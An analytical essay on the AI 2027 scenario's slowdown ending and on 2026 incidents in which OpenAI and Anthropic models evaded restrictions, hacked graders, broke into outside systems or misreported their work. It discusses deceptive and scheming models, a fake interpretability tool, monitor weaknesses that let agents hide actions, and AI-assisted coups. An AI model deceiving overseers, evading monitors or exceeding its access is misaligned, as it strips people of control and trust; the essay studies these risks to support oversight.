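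One technical reason to expect a model's important thoughts to show up in its text is that, without neuralese, a model must write down an intermediate result and read it back whenever it needs more sequential steps than it has layers. An elaborate plot should therefore be partly visible in the text. A brief one might fit within the layers, and the amount of reasoning that fits there probably grows as models get better.

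According to AI Futures Project, OpenAI researchers reported that their models had hacked the grading system in a frontier training run. The researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their chain of thought. A model with neuralese would not have needed to write that down.

Such openness is easy to lose. If a developer penalises suspicious thoughts, a model may learn to write innocent ones while behaving as before. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several leading AI companies and other organisations called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. They warned that it could fade if developers train the thoughts directly, rely more on rewards for results alone, or adopt designs that reason in vectors rather than words. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor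 a model's reasoning and to consider this when deciding how to train and release it.

OpenBrain avoids training Safer-1's thoughts to look nice. OpenAI does something similar by hiding the chain of thought from its automated graders, so they can't directly reward thoughts for looking nice. Even so, OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, that monitorability decreased. A company in OpenBrain's position might have less readable reasoning to go back to than the story assumes. Kokotajlo and Lifland also suspect that once AIs are becoming superhuman at AI research, keeping their reasoning readable will take more intense techniques than leaving the thoughts alone. They think researchers will have at least explored these techniques by 2027.

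Returning to English slows OpenBrain considerably. Safer-1 has a progress multiplier of 20, against 70 for Agent-4, so it needs three and a half months to make the algorithmic progress that Agent-4 would make in one. OpenBrain returns to roughly its summer pace. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because Safer-1 is also a new model on an older base. By January, Safer-1's successor, which has a similar readable design, roughly matches the October version of Agent-4. If that is right, the loss of speed is serious but temporary. All of these figures are guesses from AI 2027.

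The 2026 scenario gives less reason to hope that companies would accept the loss of efficiency that comes with readable reasoning. Elaris Labs keeps its model's reasoning readable at first, to protect its reputation for reliability. By August 2027 it can no longer ignore the lost efficiency and switches to neuralese. The switch turns out well because new interpretability research lets Elaris avoid the bad behaviour it had seen in earlier attempts. But Elaris switches under pressure from a rival, which makes a company less likely to wait until it is sure the change is safe.

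Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note that OpenBrain's team enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, which is alarming because OpenBrain suspects Agent-4 of planning to shape its successor. The team does this because unassisted humans could hardly keep up with research at this speed, and because it thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. In the main text, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down before Safer-1 appears, and Kokotajlo and Lifland don't explain in the note how the two accounts fit together.

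The humans can read the finished Safer-1, a real safeguard that they wouldn't have with Agent-5. But in the race ending, Agent-4 does most of its work on a disloyal successor openly, because research on aligning a model to Agent-4 looks so much like research on aligning it to the Spec. It would be much safer to build Safer-1 with only Agent-2 and Agent-3 and accept the delay.

### A readable model builds an unreadable one

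Safer-2 arrives in January 2028, after hundreds of alignment researchers spend about a month using Safer-1 as a testbed. They try a training method, read the resulting model's thoughts to see which parts of the Spec it has adopted, then change the method and try again. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding. Without them, according to AI Futures Project, the work would take hundreds of top researchers many years. The team produces many misaligned models before finding a method that instils the right goals. The old method rewarded models for appearing to have them.

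This is the biggest technical success in the story, and it assumes that a suitable method can be found within a month and that the researchers will recognise it when they find it. Nobody can test the first assumption today. The second becomes less reliable as the team tries more methods, because each one is another chance for a bad model to look good.

When few methods produce an aligned model, reading a model's thoughts has to be a very reliable test. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenBrain tries 1,000 methods, of which 20 work, and that 5% of the 980 failures produce a misaligned model whose thoughts look fine. The team then has 20 aligned models and 49 that only seem aligned, so a model that passes has a 29% chance of being aligned. If only 0.5% of the failures look fine, that chance rises to 80%.

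Choosing among methods this way also puts some pressure on the thoughts to look nice, which the team had set out to avoid. This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training on every thought, and the team could reduce it further by reserving some tests that they never use to choose a method. They would have more reason to trust a model that also passed those tests.

DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it looks for an alignment strategy that hardly slows it down and trusts its existing tests to catch any failure. It has even less expertise than OpenBrain had in August, and its next model is misaligned. In the story, readable reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two projects.

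OpenBrain goes back to models humans can't read after only about four months. Safer-3, which appears by February, has a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's. Safer-2 can read its thoughts, but humans can't.

Under the plan, Safer-2, which humans have good reason to trust, will monitor Safer-3. AI Futures Project says it "should be possible" to make Safer-3 both aligned and controlled this way. But in September, Agent-4's neuralese was as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's was to humans, so a model can't necessarily read its successor. Safer-2 has some advantages, since it is about as capable as Agent-4 was, wants to give humans an accurate picture, and can presumably use the interpretability discoveries that Agent-4 had been hiding. AI 2027 doesn't say whether those discoveries enable Safer-2 to understand Safer-3. If they do, the humans' view of Safer-3 depends on research by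 a model that was deceiving them, and they would want to check that research carefully.

Readable reasoning had also made it harder for people to use the AIs against each other. Some of the executives and officials who control OpenBrain fantasise about making its AIs secretly loyal to themselves. In November they hold back partly because this would show up in the model's thoughts. Humans can't read Safer-3's thoughts, so only another AI can check for a secret loyalty.

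By April, Safer-3 has designed Safer-4, a superintelligence. The researchers have a safety case for it, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that it is safe enough to use. The safety case seems to hold up, and tests suggest that current techniques would catch adversarial misalignment. But AIs wrote most of the safety case and most of the tests. The human researchers can't keep up, they disagree about whether the AIs are aligned, and they know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is too late. Some beg for more time but don't get it.

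In the race ending, Agent-5 also has a safety case, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as extremely convincing and subtly flawed. It rests partly on a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test and then labels Agent-5's thoughts harmless. A committee member who read both safety cases might see no difference. The reason to believe Safer-4's safety case is its history, which goes back through Safer-3 to a model whose thoughts people could read.

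A history like that depends on every step in it. If Safer-2 has a 90% chance of being aligned, and each handover to a new model has a 90% chance of preserving alignment, then Safer-4 has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of being aligned. OpenBrain intends to repeat the process indefinitely. Over ten steps, the chance falls to 35% if each step is 90% reliable, and to 90% if each is 99% reliable. Later steps might be more reliable, since the overseers get smarter and learn from experience. But a misaligned model anywhere in the chain would oversee the next one, so the process can't be relied on to correct its own mistakes.

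After going back to English, the humans therefore still have to trust an AI overseer, but they have a few months to choose the first one and much better evidence for the choice. They could use those months better by keeping Safer-2 as their leading model for longer and testing whether it can read its successors, for instance by having it examine opaque models with planted goals. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Safer-3 is still unsure whether humans might lose control of the next generation, and that it thinks it could reduce the risk if it had more freedom to proceed cautiously.

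### How much luck does this take?

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thinks only the race ending is realistic. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He accepts that AI 2027's authors don't mean it to be realistic, but guesses that he finds it even less realistic than they do. He calls it an exercise in hope, and has nothing against such exercises as long as readers know what they are. He had written one for his own research agenda the year before.

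AI 2027 concedes much of this and calls its own technical assumptions optimistic. It differs from Harms mainly on how optimistic they are.

"Miracle" seems too strong a word for the first half of the ending. Companies can cut off a shared memory, hire outsiders and question copies separately, and a careful company could prepare all of this before it had a suspect model. Agent-4's failure to resist takes more luck, though an early and well-guarded shutdown system would reduce the amount needed. The word fits Safer-2 much better, because researchers have about a month to find a training method that reliably gives an AI the intended goals, which nobody knows how to do now. If the search took six months, OpenBrain would still have a readable model that it could watch closely, but it would need a way to keep DeepCent from racing ahead.

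## What does the slowdown need from governments?

By the time OpenBrain has an aligned replacement for Agent-4, its lead over DeepCent is gone. The slowdown ending still turns out well because three things happen outside the lab. The President gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, China loses the race without starting a war, and the few people who control the AIs mostly refrain from using them to seize power. American law might allow part of the transfer of computing power. The other two depend on a Chinese AI betraying its government and on the choices of a few powerful people.

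### Where the lead comes from

The White House starts preparing in August 2027, two months before the vote. Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to take trailing American companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens America's lead. They also ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese datacentres as a last resort.

The President carries out the first plan in November. He shuts down the advanced AI projects of five companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has 10%, so OpenBrain goes from having twice DeepCent's computing power to having five times as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the total American share at about 70%, but OpenBrain doesn't get the other 20 points because that computing power is in small clusters, serves critical purposes or would be too hard to secure.

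The progress multiplier allows a rough estimate of how much of its lead OpenBrain loses in the slowdown. In August, DeepCent's multiplier is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. The estimate assumes that DeepCent keeps following OpenBrain's path two months behind, with multipliers of 25 in October, 50 in November and 70 in December, and that OpenBrain works at Safer-1's multiplier of 20 from October on. At the start of October, OpenBrain leads by the research it did in August and September, which is 25 + 50 = 75 months of work at the pace of unaided humans. The lead then shrinks as follows, in the same unit.

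| Month | OpenBrain's progress | DeepCent's progress | OpenBrain's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | 20 | 25 | 70 |
| November 2027 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| December 2027 | 20 | 70 | −10 |

Under these assumptions, DeepCent overtakes OpenBrain in late December. The estimate is about right, since the two projects are level that month in the story. For each month OpenBrain works at a multiplier of 20 instead of 70, it loses the equivalent of 50 months of unaided research, two-thirds of its initial lead.

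By February 2028, OpenBrain has a research speed multiplier of 200 and DeepCent has one of 150. OpenBrain's lead therefore grows each month by 50 months of unaided research, which DeepCent could do in about ten days. AI Futures Project attributes this slow gain to OpenBrain's "massive compute advantage". Without the merger, OpenBrain would have 60% less computing power. It would stay faster than DeepCent only if this loss cut its research speed by less than 25%, which is hard to believe because Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that research at this stage is limited mainly by a shortage of computing power for experiments. If speed rises with the square root of computing power, for example, OpenBrain's multiplier would fall to 200 × √0.4 ≈ 126, below DeepCent's 150.

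The merger restores the lead that the slowdown uses up, but even the merger may not be enough. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% in February, and AI 2027 doesn't make clear whether DeepCent's multiplier of 150 already includes this. If it does, DeepCent would have reached 250 without the attacks (150/0.6) and stayed ahead of OpenBrain despite having a fifth of the computing power. The slowdown would then need a successful sabotage campaign against a nuclear power as well as the merger. If the multiplier doesn't include the effect of the attacks, DeepCent's actual multiplier is 90 (150 × 0.6).

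### Rivals are closer in 2026

In the story, the other American companies are about six months behind OpenBrain. The models they release in July 2027 approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain could therefore slow down for a couple of months and still be ahead of them.

Real leads look shorter. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, the company with the top model changes about every seven weeks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best. These figures cover only models that the public can see, and a company may have something much better in-house, as OpenBrain does in the scenario. But *AI 2040*, also from the AI Futures Project, predicts that the winner of the race won't be far ahead and won't slow down unilaterally to reduce the risk.

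In an informal show of hands that Kokotajlo took, respondents expected the leading company to have a three-month lead and spend a third of it on safety. This is weak evidence, but one month is a useful figure to compare with the story. OpenBrain needs about a month to catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down, and another two or three to get to Safer-2. A company with only one month would have proof that its best model was misaligned but no trustworthy replacement.

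Close rivals make a merger more necessary and harder to arrange. A leader that slowed down alone would probably lose to another American company before it lost to a Chinese one, so the government would have to stop the others too. But a chief executive whose company is seven weeks behind the leader has much more to give up than one whose company is six months behind. He would also be handing his computers to the company that had just built a misaligned AI.

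Closing companies wouldn't remove open-weight models that people had already downloaded. This problem is limited because running hundreds of thousands of copies takes enormous numbers of chips, and after the merger OpenBrain owns most of the easily usable American chips. A smaller group could still misuse such a model.

### Would the Defense Production Act allow it?

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report about a government takeover of advanced AI development, suggests, as AI Futures Project does, that the Act might provide the authority. The report cites a congressional commission on China, which in 2024 called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human-level abilities.

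Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act gives the President two powers over companies. The first lets the government require a supplier to fill its order before anyone else's, and agencies use it all the time, including for software. The second is much broader. The President can make companies accept contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Governments used this power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that the allocation power has hardly been used since Korea.

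The President's plan in the story combines several actions, and the law would probably treat them differently:

- **Putting OpenBrain first in the queue.** If OpenBrain works under a defence contract, as it does in the story, the government could probably require cloud companies to serve it before their other customers. This wouldn't help much with companies that keep all their computing power for themselves. By default, the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply.
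- **Rationing computing power.** The allocation power seems to fit this best. Datacentres are facilities, computing time is a service, and both are scarce. A court might still balk at an order that moved 30% of the world's computing power to a single company.
- **Forcing companies to sell their datacentres.** The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors government spending. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.
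- **Closing a research project.** The two main powers are about supplying things, and an order to stop doing research doesn't supply anything. The government could get much the same result by allocating the project's chips to someone else.

Rozenshtein also points to the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when the government claims vast powers based on ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. But Congress clearly meant the Act to let presidents direct parts of the economy. A plan would have a reasonable chance in court if it were limited to rationing, but a poor chance if it transferred ownership.

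The President would also have to meet the Act's conditions, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarises. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and the government must have no way to meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. He could make a good case that advanced chips meet these conditions.

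He has these powers only while the Act is in force, and most of it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A House bill would extend it to 2031 but limit the priority powers to formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The responsible House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Congress has let the Act lapse before, most recently from October to November 2025. A lapse in the same two months of 2027 would leave the President in the story without the powers when he needs them. The bill's new conditions would probably matter less, since a president can declare a national emergency himself, though he would have to do it in public.

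A few sections of the Act never expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. One of them provides for voluntary agreements, which let companies coordinate in ways that might otherwise break antitrust law, as The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* explains. A full merger goes well beyond such an agreement, but companies could at least use one to share safety research or slow down together.

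Consent also solves most of the legal problems in the story. The five companies' leaders don't sue. They accept token payments for their computing power, and in return they and many of their staff get places in the merged project. Kokotajlo and Lifland say taking the datacentres from unwilling owners would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". The step therefore depends on five chief executives agreeing within about a month to give up their companies' main business. They would get seats near the top of what may become the most powerful organisation in history, which would tempt some people more than money.

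In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic if the company didn't drop its ban on using its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic resisted, and by the end of the week, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently abandoned that threat. It declared Anthropic a supply chain risk instead and banned its products across the government.

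This dispute was about terms of use, and a president facing a possible AI takeover would have a stronger case and probably more public support, but it's still a poor sign for a plan that relies on cooperation. Hegseth was also trying to remove restrictions on an AI, so a law that could help a government slow down could just as easily help it do the opposite.

An order might be useful even if it would not survive in court. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only needed a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, and the August 2027 plan could serve the same purpose in negotiations. If a company did fight, it would probably obey under protest, since disobeying is a crime, and ask a judge to suspend the order. A judge can do that within days. In the calculation above, OpenBrain loses the rest of its lead less than two months after the start of November. A government that wanted this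 option would need to prepare its legal arguments and its offer to the companies before it had a suspect model.

*A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the allocation power may be best kept for an emergency. The fork would certainly be one, but the merger has a drawback that a legal analysis doesn't show. In the AI 2027 group's January 2026 scenario, a rival company's aligned AI helps to test Agent-4 and later bargains on behalf of humans. If the government had already closed that company, humans would not have had that AI's help.

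### China loses without a war

The merger restores OpenBrain's lead and gives China a reason to attack. China has some of the world's best researchers, who could once make up for a shortage of chips with better ideas. By December 2027, AIs do all the research in both countries, so the side with more chips will eventually win. Chinese leaders see this coming. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if they can't get that.

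The two countries have been working on ways to verify an agreement, but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the technology would detect cheating by the other side. They make no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls.

In February, Safer-3 gives the President three options. He can hold back and let China overtake him, race for a decisive victory, or make a deal. Safer-3 warns that racing could lead to war, possibly nuclear, and China is already making vague threats. The President chooses to race. He reasons that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before either uses nuclear weapons.

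AI 2027 doesn't fully explain why China doesn't fight. One possible reason is that Chinese leaders increasingly take advice from DeepCent's AI, which would have little to gain from a war that might destroy its datacentres. If so, the peace depends on a misaligned AI that later betrays China.

China's most obvious target would be Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Losing that supply would do OpenBrain limited harm, because it already has most of the chips it needs for the next few months. Computing power roughly doubles each year in the story, so losing every new chip for six months would leave OpenBrain with about 30% less than otherwise, but still far more than DeepCent. The greater danger is that a war over Taiwan would spread to the datacentres or escalate to nuclear war.

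In June, Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats say they can prove it if China lets them examine the model. The Chinese refuse, suspecting a trick. The Americans then offer tests that China can run in its own datacentres, and DeepCent-2 passes. The diplomats ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security there, but the conversation makes no progress.

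A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to their power, so Safer-4 and the Americans who control it get most of them. In exchange for a few more percent of those resources, DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government.

Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 do not trust each other, so they agree to design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their bargain. They also agree to have both countries replace their chips with ones that run only Consensus-1. The public treaty is a decoy that gives both countries almost everything they want. DeepCent-2 shows China only the decoy, but Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, so the American government knows when it signs the peace treaty that China's negotiator has betrayed China.

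Human survival depends less on DeepCent-2's betrayal of China than on OpenBrain having aligned Safer-2 and its successors, and on both countries avoiding a war until July. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal to China, people might well have survived too, but the two governments would have had to make for themselves the deal they couldn't make in December, this time with far more dangerous weapons. They might have found it easier with two AIs that each told its own side the truth, or they might have fought. The American victory, including the coup of 2030 and the world government that follows, depends almost entirely on the betrayal.

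The terms also depend on who is stronger. In the January 2026 scenario, humans get only a quarter of the resources of space. OpenBrain does better in the slowdown ending because it has five times as much computing power, so the merger affects the terms of the peace as well as the race.

In the slowdown ending, alignment is easy enough for OpenBrain to solve in a month but hard enough for DeepCent to fail at, which is odd. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case each project succeeds 90% of the time, or hard, in which case each succeeds 10% of the time. Each project then has a 50% chance of success overall. If their results were independent, OpenBrain would succeed and DeepCent fail in 25% of cases. Because they face the same problem, this happens in only 9%. AI Futures Project reasonably answers that OpenBrain succeeded by giving up its lead and using hundreds of researchers,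 while DeepCent looked for a method that would hardly slow it down. That makes different results more likely than they would be for two identical projects, but it also means that the ending depends on China choosing badly.

Real diplomacy has got further than the story's in one respect. In the story, China's proposals to American diplomats in August 2027 lead nowhere. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange is due by November, so there are no results to judge yet.

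An incident channel could help at the fork by letting the Oversight Committee tell Beijing what it had found in Agent-4 before DeepCent trained a similar model. But reporting an incident is much easier than agreeing to slow down, and Trump said in the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

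### Restraint at the top

After the merger, the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Some members dream of taking over but decide to wait for a better opportunity. They fear that an AI whose reasoning people can read would give them away, that their allies would lose their nerve, or that the AIs would betray them. Other members don't want to take over.

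The committee then adopts rules that make a secret takeover harder. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, and its formal orders outrank those of any individual leader. The AIs may not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the models, except for consumers' data, so nobody can secretly ask a superintelligence for help removing a colleague.

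These rules address real dangers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, points out that people who seize power have always needed help from others, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. AIs could replace those people. The report identifies three main risks: AIs that are openly loyal to a leader, AIs with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The committee's rules deal fairly well with the first two as long as its members don't trust each other, but they do little about the third because the committee is itself the small group.

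The open logs are also of limited use because there is too much for members to read themselves. In February 2028, 400,000 copies of Safer-3, running at 75 times human speed, do as much thinking as 30 million people. Members have to rely on AI assistants to find anything suspicious, and if someone has corrupted the AIs, the assistants may be corrupt too.

The 2028 election is the committee's first real test. The Vice President is running, and Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The logs are open, so nobody on the committee can secretly use it to campaign. The members agree to give both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might otherwise tell the press.

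The candidates still compete on less equal terms than that agreement suggests. In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with instructions to make the public feel better about AI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland note that nobody tells the public about the instructions. This helps the Vice President, who is campaigning on his administration's record on AI. He trails badly in March but leads by five points in September, after the treaty with China. His opponent wants Congress to control the AIs. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this without learning much about the committee.

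### Who holds power at the end?

Life in 2029 is comfortable for almost everyone, and AI Futures Project expects most people to do much better than they would have hoped in 2025. But even the richest people rank below the few who control the AIs. The government uses a superintelligent surveillance system, mostly against real crime. People can ask the AI on their phones for advice, and it tries to answer honestly except on certain topics. The AI's skill at public relations also reduces much of the dissent.

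AI Futures Project argues that people would eventually notice that the committee holds the real power and demand control. The committee would then have to give up that power or subvert democracy to keep it. Members who favour democracy could alert Congress. If the committee split, neither side would have all the AIs, and Congress would have some real influence.

On the other hand, some members are ambitious, and some may fear what an investigation would find in their past. The AI might also offer them a plan with almost no risk of failure, perhaps even one that looked democratic. The members have probably settled the matter among themselves by the end of 2028, without the public knowing.

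In 2025 the group called both outcomes plausible. By July 2026 it was describing AI 2027 as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", which nearly rules out a committee that hands its power back. The later description fits the story's closing years better. The committee treats both candidates fairly, but AI 2027 never shows it giving up any power, and by 2030 its AI has helped to overthrow several foreign governments. Still, "irreversible" is too strong, because the ending deliberately leaves the committee's choice open.

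The merger is part of the problem because it removes the other American companies that could have competed with the committee's AI or exposed its misuse. Removing them also gives OpenBrain enough of a lead to proceed with some caution. A government that kept several companies in the race would spread power more widely, but it would need all of them to slow down at once.

### Oversight in 2026

No real body has all of the Oversight Committee's powers, which include stopping a model, rewriting its rules and reading all of its logs. The arrangements that companies and the White House announced in September 2026 are weaker, but they also concentrate less power.

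On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). In AI 2027, such evaluators could have repeated the noise test on Agent-4 without Agent-3's help. Unlike the committee's members, who might gain control of a superintelligence by voting to continue, the evaluators wouldn't. But letting evaluators in doesn't commit a company to stopping when they object.

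On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). If an auditor found an AI like Agent-4 this month, the company that built it would still decide whether to shut it down.

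## What have AI companies done when their own models misbehaved?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after their own models overstepped their limits. Neither company waited for proof that a model was plotting against it, which is better than the committee did in the race ending. But most of the stops lasted days or weeks and covered only part of the work. Neither company has had to shut down a model it depended on and rebuild from an older one, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending.

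### Five decisions

OpenAI's first case involved a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it repeatedly got around restrictions that blocked its task. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July, several weeks after it had restored limited access for employees.

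Also in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI also slowed down because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

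OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got onto the internet and queried a public chatbot on 20 September. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also links the pause to reports that the company's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

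In the same weeks, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that in tests the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the interview. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause.

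Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, adds that it also paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

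| Case | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | What continued | How long, and what ended it | Older model restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Committee, slowdown ending | Noise test, probe alarms, leaked memo | Officials and executives, 6–4 | Agent-4's shared memory, then Agent-4 | Agent-4 at first, then research with older models | Permanent; Safer-1 replaced Agent-4 | Yes, including Agent-3 |
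| OpenAI, long-horizon model | Model got around restrictions | OpenAI; nobody named | Internal access to the model | Not stated | Length not stated; new tests, training and monitoring | No; the same model came back after more training |
| OpenAI, after Hugging Face | Break-in by agents; Astra's possible cyber abilities | OpenAI; nobody named | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release; the largest run; many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run; new security requirements | No |
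| OpenAI, September | Agent reached the internet | OpenAI; nobody named | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Security tests with AI agents | 11 days; repairs and tighter isolation | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in tests | OpenAI; Jain explained it | Public release | Plans to reuse the base model | Permanent for this version | No; GPT-6 Astra was already out |
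| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access to real systems | Anthropic; nobody named | Cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training, as far as its post indicates | Up to several weeks; new monitoring and isolation; some environments still paused on 31 August | No |

### Acting on suspicion

OpenAI treated inconclusive evidence about its model Astra as a reason to slow down, whereas at OpenBrain inconclusive evidence is part of the case for carrying on. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company put Astra under its strictest security rules and paused many workloads until they complied. It didn't conclude that Astra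 had these abilities until 1 September. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

An ability is easier to demonstrate than a motive, though. Once Astra has broken into a test system, its ability to do so is clear. The committee has to judge Agent-4's motives, and Agent-4 has every reason to behave well when watched.

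In August, OpenAI described a monitoring rule that is closer to the committee's problem. When the monitoring system detects what looks like a serious security violation, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Nobody at OpenBrain could have shown that the alarms about Agent-4 were false, so a rule like this would have stopped it long before the committee met.

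A company can accept this rule much more easily for a single training run than for its best model, because pausing one run for an afternoon gives a rival almost no advantage.

The rule also depends on people taking alarms seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

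### Who could check?

In the story, government employees sit on the committee and hear the researchers' case directly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their pauses don't mention any government role in the decisions. The accounts mostly use "we" and don't reveal whether anyone disagreed, so outsiders can't compare any internal arguments with the committee's.

OpenAI ended its September pause by resuming training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival that wanted to match the pause couldn't have known from OpenAI's announcements that it was over.

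Two outside groups, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

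Anthropic's accounts show how much a company can miss when it investigates itself. It first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, it noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Rep. Casar's office had already complained that an incident from April went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic did not begin looking until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

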